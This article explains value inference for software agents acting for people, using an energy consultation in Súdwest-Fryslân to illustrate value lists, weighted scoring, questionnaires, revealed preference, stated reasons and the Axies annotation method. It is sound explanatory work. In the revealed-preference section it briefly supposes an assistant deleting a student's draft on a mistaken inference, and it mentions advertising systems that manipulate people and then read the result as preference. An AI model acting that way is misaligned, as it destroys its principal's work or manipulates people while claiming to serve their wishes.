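# Inferring the values of people and organisations to guide autonomous agents

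## What it means to infer values, and why an agent needs it

Value inference means finding out which values matter in a decision, how each person or organisation ranks them, and how to represent many people's rankings together, so that software agents can act on the result. Most research on it comes from multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that studies programs acting for different people in a shared setting. This research takes its concept of a value from psychology.

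In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted its residents on future energy policy. About 2% of them, 1,376 people, took part (Itten and Mouter, 2022, *When digital mass participation meets citizen deliberation*). Each divided 100 points among six options, including "The market decides" and "The residents do it themselves" (TU Delft, *Energy in Súdwest-Fryslân*).

Suppose that one of these residents, Anke, later leaves her energy decisions to a software agent. The agent knows that she gave most of her points to the option of residents generating their own energy. A developer then proposes a solar field outside the village, with shares for anyone who lives there. Anke was never asked about such a plan, and the agent can't tell from her points alone why she preferred home generation. If she wants to run her own supply, a share in someone else's field is a poor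 substitute, though it is a fair one if she likes working with her neighbours. If she expected home generation to be cheap, the answer depends on the price of a share. If she wanted to keep the Frisian horizon clear, she would probably vote against the field. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) lists all four considerations among the reasons residents gave for backing home generation.

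The agent could go back and ask Anke. That is sensible for one solar field, but an agent that asks every time saves her little work. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, the problem of making autonomous systems act in line with human values. It concluded that autonomy is one of the main reasons researchers give for working on the problem, partly because nobody can foresee every situation an autonomous agent will meet. It also found that definitions varied from paper to paper and were sometimes missing, so the terms need defining first.

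### Values, and some things that are not values

A value is an abstract motive, such as safety or freedom, that people use to judge options and justify choices. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose account is the standard one, defines values in *Basic Human Values* as "desirable, trans-situational goals" that differ in importance and serve as guiding principles. In a later summary (2022), he adds that values usually influence everyday decisions without people being aware of it. People notice their values when an action they are considering would serve one cherished value and harm another. This is one reason researchers infer values rather than simply asking people about them.

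A preference over options is different from a value. Anke's preference for home generation concerns one item on a list, and it is of little use once the list changes. It also leaves her motive unclear. As Liscio and colleagues point out, someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, economic efficiency, both, or neither.

Goals are harder to separate from values because Schwartz uses the word "goal" in the definition of values, though multiagent researchers use it more narrowly. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent whose model of its user separates goals, which reflect the requirements of the task, from value preferences. Having panels on the roof by October is a goal in this sense. Anke can complete it, whereas nobody ever completes a value such as self-determination.

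A value system is the relative importance that a person or group gives to a set of values. It may change with the setting. In an example from Murukannaiah and colleagues, Charlie is visually impaired and puts safety before privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with friends. When Dave, a friend he trusts, comes along, Charlie does not need to give up his privacy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that values hold across situations. Inferring Anke's values is useful because they carry over from decisions she has made to decisions she has not. If their order changed with every decision, her value system would be no more useful than a record of her past preferences. The usual compromise is to estimate a value system for one kind of decision, such as energy policy, and to rely on it only there.

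### Principals, stakeholders and norms

Anke and her agent belong to a sociotechnical system, in which people, organisations and software agents act together under shared norms. Anke is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) treats principal and agent as a pair in which the agent contributes automation and the principal is accountable for what the agent does. In this account, the principal's accountability increases with the agent's autonomy. If the agent votes for a solar field that Anke would have hated, she is still accountable for the vote.

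A stakeholder is anyone the decision affects, whether or not an agent represents them. In an example from Murukannaiah and colleagues, a hospital transfers a patient. The nurse and the physician are principals, while the patient is generally only a stakeholder. The farmer next to the proposed solar field may also be only a stakeholder. Most of the 98% of residents who never filled in the survey are too, and there is no direct evidence of their values.

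Norms are shared expectations or rules of conduct that members of a group can follow or break. Ajmeri and colleagues call values intrinsic motivators and norms extrinsic ones, and count laws, guidelines and contracts among the norms. People may deviate from a norm if they can justify doing so. The difference between values and norms matters for inference because both can produce the same behaviour. If the village expects people to consult the neighbours before they build, Anke may do so without caring about cooperation.

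### Scoring an option

Knowing that Anke ranks landscape above cost does not yet tell an agent what to do about a solar field. Somebody has to say what landscape means for solar fields. That is the job of a grounding: a rule or function that says how far each option or action serves each value. The number it gives to one option for one value is the alignment score. Much of the literature combines these scores with a person's weights in a weighted sum:

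score of option o = w₁ × a₁(o) + w₂ × a₂(o) + … + wₘ × aₘ(o)

Here m is the number of values, a₁(o) is the alignment score of option o for the first value, and w₁ is the weight the person gives that value. The weights are positive and sum to one. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, use this form because it is simple and easy to interpret.

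This example uses two of the town's options and three values, with invented alignment scores from 0 to 10. Anke's weights are 0.5 for self-determination, 0.3 for nature and landscape, and 0.2 for cost-effectiveness.

| Option | Self-determination (0.5) | Nature and landscape (0.3) | Cost-effectiveness (0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents do it themselves | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 5.8 |
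| Large-scale generation in a few places | 3 | 7 | 8 | 1.5 + 2.1 + 1.6 = 5.2 |

The agent picks the first option. If the weights were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, Anke would still rank the three values in the same order, but the totals would be 5.35 and 5.65 and the agent would pick the second option. The second option would also win under the original weights if Anke could not stand panels on old farm roofs, so that the first option scored 1 for landscape instead of 4 and its total fell to 4.9. An agent can therefore have Anke's ranking right and still choose wrongly because the weights are slightly off or because it has misunderstood one value.

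The scale of the alignment scores matters just as much, because calling one value "twice as important" as another has no definite meaning until the scales are fixed. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver with two routes and two values, efficiency (measured by time) and sustainability (measured by fuel). The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. With weights of 2 and 1, which order the routes just as 2/3 and 1/3 would, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway. The highway ranks higher even though it is slower and the driver cares more about efficiency. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on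 the units of measurement. If fuel were measured in a unit twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve to −1.0 and −0.6, the totals would become −4.6 and −4.8, and the city route would rank higher.

The highway example also shows that the formula assumes enough of one value can make up for a shortage of another. Not everyone thinks this way. A neighbour of Anke's may hold that no saving justifies turbines in view of the churchyard. A weighted sum can represent this view only by putting nearly all the weight on landscape, which then misdescribes how he makes every other decision. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that the assumption is strict and limits the value systems their model can express. Murukannaiah and colleagues doubt that value preferences can in general be interpreted as expected utilities.

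Some authors use rankings instead of numerical weights. Liscio and colleagues define a value system as a ranking in which, for any two values, a person either prefers one or holds them equal. They admit that a real person might find two values incomparable. A ranking requires less precise evidence than a set of weights, which helps when the only evidence is a few choices. But Anke's two sets of weights give the same ranking and lead to opposite choices, so an agent that has only the ranking needs a further rule. For example, it could let the top value decide and use the others to break ties, which would send the driver through the city.

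Researchers also disagree about whose grounding to use. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) treats a person's interpretation of each value as part of their value system, which contains a table of their own alignment scores as well as the weights. In the paper's example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, and score each option from 1 to 7 on power, tradition and safety. The second friend gives car sharing the higher safety score because he thinks he drives badly. The first friend gives the private car 7 on every value and car sharing 1, and the fourth does the reverse. No change of weights could reconcile the first friend with the fourth, because the weighted totals stay at 7 and 1 as long as the weights sum to one.

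Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume instead that a society largely agrees on the grounding and that people differ in their weights. In their 2026 work on learning agents' value systems, they suggest this is plausible in medicine, where there is broad agreement on what autonomy or beneficence requires. They give fairness as a counterexample, since it can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the work. The assumption makes people's weights comparable. If Anke and her neighbour mean different things by landscape, a weight of 0.3 is not the same priority for both of them. It seems unlikely, however, that a town could agree on what a wind turbine does to a landscape.

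### From three tasks to four

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps. The process starts from behavioural data, meaning what people do and the reasons they give for it. Value identification lists the values relevant to the decision. Value estimation works out one person's value system over that list. Value aggregation derives one or more value systems that represent a group.

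Value identification can start from two existing lists in psychology. Schwartz's theory names ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. Values of openness to change are opposite those of conservation, and values of self-enhancement are opposite those of self-transcendence. Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. A later version of the theory has 19 narrower values. Schwartz and Cieciuch's *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* tested the questionnaire for this version on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. The other list comes from moral foundations theory, which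 Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed to explain why moralities differ across cultures yet share themes. It began with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and in 2023 its proponents split fairness into equality and proportionality.

Both lists aim to cover human life in general, and Liscio and colleagues consider such lists too generic for practical use. Anke's self-determination fits under self-direction and her landscape under universalism, which includes protecting nature, but cost-effectiveness has no obvious place among the ten values. Liscio and colleagues favour context-specific values, which researchers name and define for one kind of decision.

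An error in one step can easily look like an error in another. Liscio and colleagues imagine Amber, who takes part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules and whose estimated value system differs greatly from society's. The list of values may lack one she holds, or the estimate may rest on a misreading of her behaviour. Amber may also dispute that she differs from society, in which case the aggregation needs to be rechecked. Finding out which explanation is right requires a conversation with Amber, which is why the framework includes self-reflection and deliberation.

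The three steps leave out the grounding. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) say that value inference does not cover value learning, their name for working out from human examples how far a decision serves a value. The gap is easy to miss because estimation from choices requires some grounding. Anke's points show her priorities only if someone has already said which options go with which values. In the energy study, the researchers did this with a table of ones and zeros. Value learning, the fourth task, is to learn that table, or a finer version of it, from evidence. It comes after identification because it needs a list of values, and it can use different evidence from estimation. For example, a questionnaire might supply the grounding while observed choices supply the weights.

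### One principal or a whole system

Liscio and colleagues distinguish two levels at which the results of value inference are useful. At the micro level, an agent aligns its actions with one person's value system, as Anke's agent would. This requires a grounding and one value system, but apparently no aggregation. Other people's values still matter at this level, because Anke's vote affects the farmer next door, and Murukannaiah and colleagues want agents to model the value preferences of everyone their actions affect.

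At the macro level, inferred values help to set norms or policies for the whole system. Something close to this happened in Súdwest-Fryslân, although no software agents acted for the residents. A citizen forum turned the results of the consultation into recommendations, and Itten and Mouter report that the municipal council approved them unanimously.

The two uses are sensitive to different mistakes. If the estimate of Anke's weights is wrong, her agent will serve her badly, but a policy based on 1,376 people will hardly change. A value missing from the list, or a grounding that is wrong about how turbines affect a landscape, distorts the results for everyone, and surveying more people won't correct it.

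## Choosing the evidence: surveys, choices and stated reasons

So far, the only evidence Anke's agent has about her is how she divided 100 points in 2020. To learn more, it could give her a questionnaire about her values, record what she buys and votes for, or ask her to explain a choice. A questionnaire covers her life in general but contains nothing about solar fields. Her choices concern real things and require her to give something up, but they don't show why she made them. A stated reason, the explanation she gives for a choice, directly addresses why she made it, but it is useful only if it is the real reason.

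### What a questionnaire measures

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire asks about values indirectly. Each item briefly describes a person, such as someone who likes to make her own decisions and not depend on others, or someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents say how much they resemble that person, choosing one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) explains that people who have never put their values into abstract terms can still recognise them in somebody else. His older questionnaire, which asks people to rate terms such as "equality" and "wealth", works only if they already know their abstract values and can report them accurately.

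GESIS, a German social science institute, sets out the scoring for the 21-item version, which the European Social Survey used for its first eleven rounds. The researcher first reverses the answers so that 6 means the closest resemblance. She then averages the items for each value, three for universalism and two for every other value. Finally, she subtracts the respondent's average over all 21 items from each of these averages, a step called centring.

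Suppose Anke averages 5.5 on self-direction and 4.8 over all the items, while her neighbour averages 5.0 and 3.9. Her raw score for self-direction is higher, but after centring hers is 0.7 and his is 1.1, so self-direction stands out more among his values than among hers. Anke sees herself in most of the portraits, and centring corrects for this habit. It also fits Schwartz's theory, in which behaviour depends on how a person's values compare with each other.

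Borg and Bardi show in *Centering Ratings on Values* that a respondent's average rating can carry meaning and need not be only a habit of answering. Perhaps Anke really does care more about more things. An agent that works with weights loses little by ignoring this, since her weights sum to one in any case. But centred scores can't be used directly as weights, because some are negative, and turning a score of 0.7 into a share of Anke's priorities takes a further assumption.

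### Hypothetical answers and the case for them

Liscio and colleagues argue that direct questions about values often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do. They also object that surveys do not tie priorities to a context. Anke may see herself in the portrait of someone who looks after nature, but her answer does not show whether she thinks a solar field protects nature or spoils it. The universalism score is even vaguer because the 21-item version combines care for nature with equal treatment and a willingness to listen to people who are different. A resident who loves the landscape but is indifferent to the rest therefore gets a middling score. *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, 2024) also cites a study by Boyd and colleagues in which values found in free text, such as Facebook posts, predicted behaviour better than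 questionnaire answers.

Schwartz deliberately left context out of his measure of values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) discusses four possible goals for one's country that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart used to sort people into materialists and post-materialists, based on which goals they preferred. One of the materialist goals was "fighting rising prices". When other researchers replaced it with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs goal produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices goal produced more when inflation was high. People's deepest motives seem unlikely to have followed the economy so closely. Schwartz adds that people can hold the same opinion because of different values. Someone who puts free speech first may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant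 fringe group that fears the government.

This is a good argument for leaving solar fields out of a questionnaire about life in general, but it is less helpful to an agent that has to decide about a solar field. Schwartz accepts that people's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones, and notes that researchers can rewrite the instructions to ask about work, for example.

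The other defence of questionnaires is that they are quick to complete and psychologists have tested them widely. Nine out of ten people finish the 21-item version in two to five minutes, and the 57-item version in four to eight. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the longer version to 9,590 people and found that it consistently measured all 19 of the narrower values.

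But such tests mostly show that a questionnaire works for groups. Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.57 for the values in the 21-item version and 0.72 for the 19 values in the longer one. Reliability here means how closely the answers to the items for one value agree, where 1 is perfect. Random errors largely cancel out in the average of a thousand respondents, but not when an agent relies on two answers from Anke. Even group averages can be hard to compare. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews earlier studies of the 21-item version that could separate only seven values and found no firm basis for comparing countries' averages.

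### What choices reveal

Economists have long preferred to look at what people do. Under Paul Samuelson's principle of revealed preference, a person who takes one option when she could have had another shows that she prefers it. Nobody has to imagine a hypothetical situation, and an agent that handles Anke's purchases already has the records. To infer her values from her preferences, the agent also needs a grounding that links the options to values.

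Revealed preference assumes that people choose rationally. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumed she was rational would have to conclude that she likes losing sleep over deadlines she then misses. An observer who assumed instead that she overvalues short-term pleasures might infer that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant that believed this might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

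People also profess values that they do not act on, which researchers call the value-action gap. An observer can't tell from this gap alone whether the words or the actions are misleading. A man who praises sustainability but has no solar panels may be exaggerating, or he may rent his house. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during negotiations because her manager tells her to. They say that people make such compromises in the short term and return to their values over longer periods. If they are right, a month of someone's behaviour is much weaker evidence than several years of it. But a longer record won't clarify the man's values if he rents, because he would face the same constraint every year.

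### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

A deeper problem with choices would remain even if the agent had a complete record of them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer R from it.

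Suppose Anke's supplier offers her a green contract and a cheaper grey one every autumn, and she always takes the green one. Three very different people would make the same choice. The numbers in this example follow a construction in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper.

| Who Anke might be | Value of green | Value of grey | How she chooses | What a helpful agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competent chooser who wants clean power | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value | Renew the green contract |
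| A bargain hunter who always reads the price list the wrong way round | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value, by mistake | Switch to grey |
| A creature of habit who wants neither | 0 | 0 | Ticks last year's box | Either |

Another twenty autumns of green contracts would fit all three descriptions equally well. The agent could wait for a year in which the green contract is cheaper, which might rule out the misread price list, but some other error could still explain Anke's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer can give a value of 1 to whatever she would do, or give it −1 and assume that she always picks the worst action, or give no value to anything and call the whole pattern habit. Any reward function fits, because there is always a planner that produces the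 observed behaviour from it.

A separate, older difficulty is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when a person chooses perfectly, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer who watches the person in enough different settings can deal with the troublesome part of that ambiguity. But more settings do not help when the person's competence is also unknown.

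An agent that acts on its guess about a person's values risks high regret, which is the difference between the best result it could have achieved for the person and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. The agent cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

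Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the same data by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. An explanation of Anke consists of a reward function and a planner. Running the planner to obtain her behaviour takes only a few extra lines, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces her behaviour. The habit explanation is that program with a note that she wants nothing, and the competent one is the same program with a rule that gives a value of 1 to whatever she does, so both are about as short as an explanation can be.

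A true account of Anke is probably longer, because she is competent at some things and biased about others, and the account would have to specify which and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include details like this. Applying Occam's razor would then lead us to choose an empty explanation over the true one. It also wouldn't separate the true explanation from its exact opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only two minus signs.

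The proof that the empty explanations are short assumes a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is longer, citing the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument about the minus signs does not depend on this conjecture, and is enough to show that simplicity cannot make the inference work.

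### Assumptions that restore an answer

Yet people guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what others tend to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these beliefs, which the two call normative assumptions, cannot come from observation alone. Shah and colleagues examine several candidate assumptions.

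One assumption is that a person chooses in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, since the bargain hunter might mistake the highest price for the lowest on every list. Shah and colleagues admit that it is also a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases for different tasks. It seems safe to assume that someone chooses the same way from one energy contract to the next, but not that they choose contracts the same way they vote on a solar field.

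A more powerful assumption is that people are nearly competent. This rules out the bargain hunter, but whether it rules out the creature of habit depends on what "competent" means. Someone who wants nothing never chooses badly by her own standards, so to rule out the creature of habit, the agent has to assume that Anke would have chosen differently if she had wanted something else. That is reasonable for her thermostat, which she adjusts often and whose effects she feels within the hour, but much less reasonable for a contract she renews once a year from a confusing price list.

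The agent could also study Anke on tasks where it already knows her goal, such as finding the cheapest contract on a list. If she picked the most expensive one, the agent would learn how she goes wrong and could correct for that error in other tasks. This seems the best of the three assumptions because the agent can partly test it, though testing takes time and Anke may be more careful with her own money. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on behaviour paired with known goals, without assuming any particular theory of human error. The model performs well on simulated tasks, but this approach works only when the behaviour in use is of the same kind as the behaviour in training.

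Guessing at a person's biases is risky. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that a wrong model of how someone chooses almost always leads to wrong conclusions about what they want. Even a correct model may not be enough. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but take the $100 when day 30 arrives. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that such people's behaviour alone reveals too little to identify the best course of action for them.

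A known bias can sometimes help, however. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her path doesn't reveal which one she wants. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference. An agent can also look for evidence unaffected by the bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that people's mistaken beliefs about the results of their actions should distort demonstrations in particular, because demonstrations require planning. If Anke is bad at predicting what solar panels will yield, the agent could show her the results of two plans and ask which she prefers.

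### What stated reasons add

The agent could more simply ask Anke why she takes the green contract. Strictly speaking, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because her answer is also behaviour. She could explain herself out of habit or believe her motives are the opposite of what they are. The agent can learn from her answer only if it assumes that people's explanations usually have something to do with their motives. Most people would probably accept that more readily than the assumption that Anke understands her energy bill.

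The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a principled defence of treating stated reasons as evidence of values. According to Liscio and colleagues, he rejects the idea that valuing something is just a form of desiring it. One can value a colleague's leadership skills without wanting them for oneself. Scheffler calls valuing "deliberatively consequential", meaning that a person who values something treats considerations about it as reasons when she decides what to do. If Anke values privacy, she will count it against a smart meter that reports her consumption every hour. If privacy never occurs to her, it is doubtful that she values it much, even if she said she did on a questionnaire. So when a person deliberates about her values to make a choice, those values should appear in the reason she gives. Liscio and colleagues rely on this argument to give stated reasons priority over choices when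 the two conflict.

Jonathan Haidt, one of the psychologists behind moral foundations theory, argued in 2001 that people usually reach moral judgments by quick intuition and find their reasons afterwards, like a lawyer defending a client. Anke may dislike the solar field at first sight because she dislikes the developer, and then talk about the landscape because it sounds better. The agent would learn more from her stated reason about which arguments her village respects than about why she dislikes the field.

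Liscio and colleagues reply that they study valuing as a deliberative process, to support public participation and make it legitimate, and are not trying to model how individuals make moral decisions. This is a good reply for a municipality, because a council that has to defend its energy policy needs reasons that residents will stand by in public, whatever first moved them. But it changes the target of the inference from the values that drive a person to the values she is prepared to defend. An agent that has to predict how Anke will feel about the solar field once it is there still faces Haidt's objection. An agent that votes on her behalf falls between these two cases, since she is accountable for the vote and may have to explain it to the farmer next door.

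Stated reasons are also hard to collect and interpret. In Súdwest-Fryslân, 876 of the 1,376 participants wrote at least one reason, and the other 500 didn't explain their points. A person or program then had to interpret 3,229 short texts. People can also misreport their reasons if they expect to gain from it, as they can when answering a questionnaire.

### Do people find their values or construct them?

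All of this assumes that Anke already has a value system for the evidence to reveal. One of the propositions Liscio put forward with his dissertation is that people construct their value preferences at the time of the decision. If so, Anke may have no ranking of landscape against cost for solar fields until somebody asks her.

Armstrong and Mindermann collect some evidence that people make up at least some of their priorities on the spot. Even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the options. The influence of social security numbers on prices is further evidence. However, gambles and prices are quite different from values such as freedom or security. If people made up all their priorities on the spot, it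 would also be hard to explain why Schwartz finds the same circle of values in so many countries. Yet the circle shows only which values tend to go together, not whether Anke would give the same ranking next year.

Large events can change people's answers. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes test interviews for a new 20-item version of the portrait questionnaire. Ukrainian refugees in Germany asked the interviewers whether they should answer as the person they were before the war or the person they were now. The researchers added the word "now" to the instructions.

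Most plausibly, people bring fairly stable broad priorities to a decision and work out on the spot how these apply to the case at hand. A general questionnaire can therefore capture those priorities and still fail to predict Anke's view of a solar field, and the way a question is asked can influence the answer. An agent should record the wording, order and date of its questions along with the replies, and ask again later in a different order.

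The agent's own actions can also influence the evidence. Tzeng and Dignum point out that values and behaviour shape each other. Armstrong and Mindermann describe advertising systems that manipulate people into buying a product and then infer that those people like it. Anke's agent would make the same mistake if it renewed the green contract for five years without asking her and then counted the five renewals as evidence of her values.

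Which evidence to collect first depends on the decision and on who is available to answer.

| Situation | Evidence to start with | Main danger | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad priorities of a large population | Portrait questionnaire with centred scores | Scores do not show what a value means for a particular decision | Add questions about the decision itself |
| Frequent choices with quick, visible results, such as heating a house | Choices | Habit, or a constraint such as renting | Set a task with a known goal |
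| Rare or confusing choices, such as energy contracts | Choices with stated reasons | Errors that look like preferences | Show the outcomes and ask for a comparison |
| A public decision that officials must justify | Stated reasons with choices | Many people give no reason | Compare those who explained their choices with those who did not |
| A new kind of decision for one person | Stated reasons, with a questionnaire as background | The person forms a view while answering | Ask again later, in a different order |
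| A stakeholder whom nobody can ask | Past choices | Almost any motive may fit | Treat the estimate as a guess and avoid irreversible actions |

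## Finding the values that matter in a setting and recognising them in text

The residents of Súdwest-Fryslân who explained their points wrote more than three thousand short texts. To learn from these texts, Anke's agent needs a list of values and a way to tell which of them each text expresses. If landscape is not on the list, the agent will not record that Anke cares about it, however often she writes about the horizon.

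### A general list or a new one

The quickest option is to use Schwartz's ten values, or the 19 in his later version. Psychologists have tested them across cultures for decades, so a town that uses them can compare its residents with people elsewhere, or with its own residents ten years later. Much of the labelled text available for training software also uses a general list. A town that draws up its own list has to test it and label text for it from scratch, and has no existing results to compare with its own.

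In return, the values fit the decision. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, imagine asking a resident to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence, and then between security and self-direction. They expect the first choice to be easier for the resident and more useful to the council. A value's meaning can also change between settings. Privacy may mean being left alone or controlling one's personal data, and a list of values for social media would need the second definition.

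Value sensitive design, a family of methods for building technology that takes human values into account, combines the two approaches. It starts from a general set of values that its proponents consider relevant to every design task. Designers then find out what these values mean to the people affected and how those people rank them, using discussion cards or scenarios about the technology's use. They also look for tensions between values and try to resolve them. Pommeranz and others, cited by Liscio and colleagues, pointed out that most people do not naturally reflect on their values and need something concrete to start them off. A resident asked to name the values at stake in a solar field, for example, may well say only "fairness".

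### How Axies draws up a list

In Axies, a small group of annotators reads some of the opinions collected in a consultation and works out which values lie behind them. Liscio and colleagues ran it on 3,221 reasons from the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation and 59,461 from a Dutch consultation on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. One participant wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again, saying that loneliness was killing more people than the virus. An annotator might record mental health as the value, although the text never mentions it.

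59,461 opinions are too many for annotators to read, and a random sample would contain a lot of repetition. Axies therefore uses a language model to turn each opinion into a vector of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It makes a vector for each value by adding up the vectors of its name and keywords and scaling the result to length one. For each unread opinion, the software finds the distance to the nearest opinion someone in the group has already read or the nearest value on the annotator's own list, whichever is closer. It then shows the annotator the opinion for which this distance is greatest.

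Suppose three opinions remain. One about turbines near the church is 0.1 away from something already covered, one about panels on farm roofs is 0.3 away, and one about electricity bills is 0.6 away. The annotator sees the one about bills next because it is the farthest away. If she adds cost to her list, other complaints about bills move down the queue.

Annotators work alone at this stage. After reading each opinion, an annotator can add a value with a name and keywords, or change one she already has, and the software suggests five related words as further keywords. She stops when new opinions no longer change her list, and a chart of her recent changes helps her judge this. She can also call up opinions close to a particular value to sharpen its description. In the trial, this took a little over an hour per topic, and the annotators each listed 11 to 13 values on average.

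The group then meets to merge the lists. The software shows the two most similar values first. The people who proposed them explain what they meant, if necessary by going back to the opinions that gave them the idea. The group can merge the two values, reword them to make the difference clearer, or leave them alone. Merging took the groups between 105 and 120 minutes per topic. Finally, the annotators check each value against Schwartz's description of a value, leaving out the requirement that it hold across situations. They also write a defining goal, which states what a person who holds the value wants.

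The software looks for opinions unlike those already covered, so a concern that only five residents mention has a good chance of getting onto the list. For the same reason, the list does not show how many people hold each value. It also cannot include a concern that nobody wrote down. Liscio and colleagues note that their COVID-19 list comes from residents and may miss the values of healthcare workers.

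### How the lists compared with Schwartz's

Six annotators worked in two groups of three, and each group produced a list of values for each topic. One group's energy list had 14 values, including landscape preservation, energy independence, sustainability and distrust. The other group's had 13, including nature and landscape, freedom, local benefit and inevitability.

Two graduate students with a background in policy-making then rated every value from 1 to 5 for how much knowing citizens' preferences about it would help a policymaker. For energy policy, the energy values were rated far higher than Schwartz's, with a Cliff's delta of 0.92. This is the probability that a randomly chosen energy value has a higher rating than a randomly chosen Schwartz value, minus the probability of the reverse. For COVID-19 policy, the figure was 0.66. The smaller gap makes sense because the pandemic affected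 most of life, so Schwartz's general values suited it better than they suited energy policy.

Another 72 people, recruited online, judged how clear the values were and used them to label 100 opinions on each topic. They found Schwartz's values clearer than the energy values. Distrust was the least clear, and its defining goal was that governments and large companies should not be in charge of solving citizens' problems. But when labelling opinions, they used the context-specific values more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about where those values applied. Agreement was low with every list and, on average, poor with Schwartz's.

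Liscio and colleagues also checked whether two groups working separately would arrive at the same values. For each pair of values from the two lists, they divided the number of opinions labelled with both by the number labelled with at least one. Every value overlapped with at least one value on the other list, and they conclude that no value was exclusive to one group. This is a weak test, because a value needs only one shared opinion to pass. Only one group listed sustainability by name, so an agent using the other list would presumably have to file Anke's worries about the climate under nature and landscape.

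The results favour a context-specific list for a single decision, but the evidence is thin. All six annotators were researchers working on values, and the two raters had already done a similar exercise for an earlier paper. Liscio and colleagues also did not compare Axies with a group that read opinions without the software, so it is unclear how much the software's choice of texts contributes. A town could keep its list partly comparable with others by noting the closest Schwartz value beside each of its own. That would work for self-direction and universalism, which both matched several energy values, but less well for tradition and stimulation, which matched almost none.

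### From word lists to language models

Liscio treats recognising the listed values in text as a separate step called value classification. A text may express no value, one or several, so the software has to make a yes-or-no decision for each value on the list.

The oldest method uses a dictionary. Experts list words associated with each value, and a program counts them in the text. Anyone can see why the program chose a label, and the program needs no training. But the comment about nursing homes contains no obvious word for mental health, and a dictionary might count "killer" as a sign of a different value.

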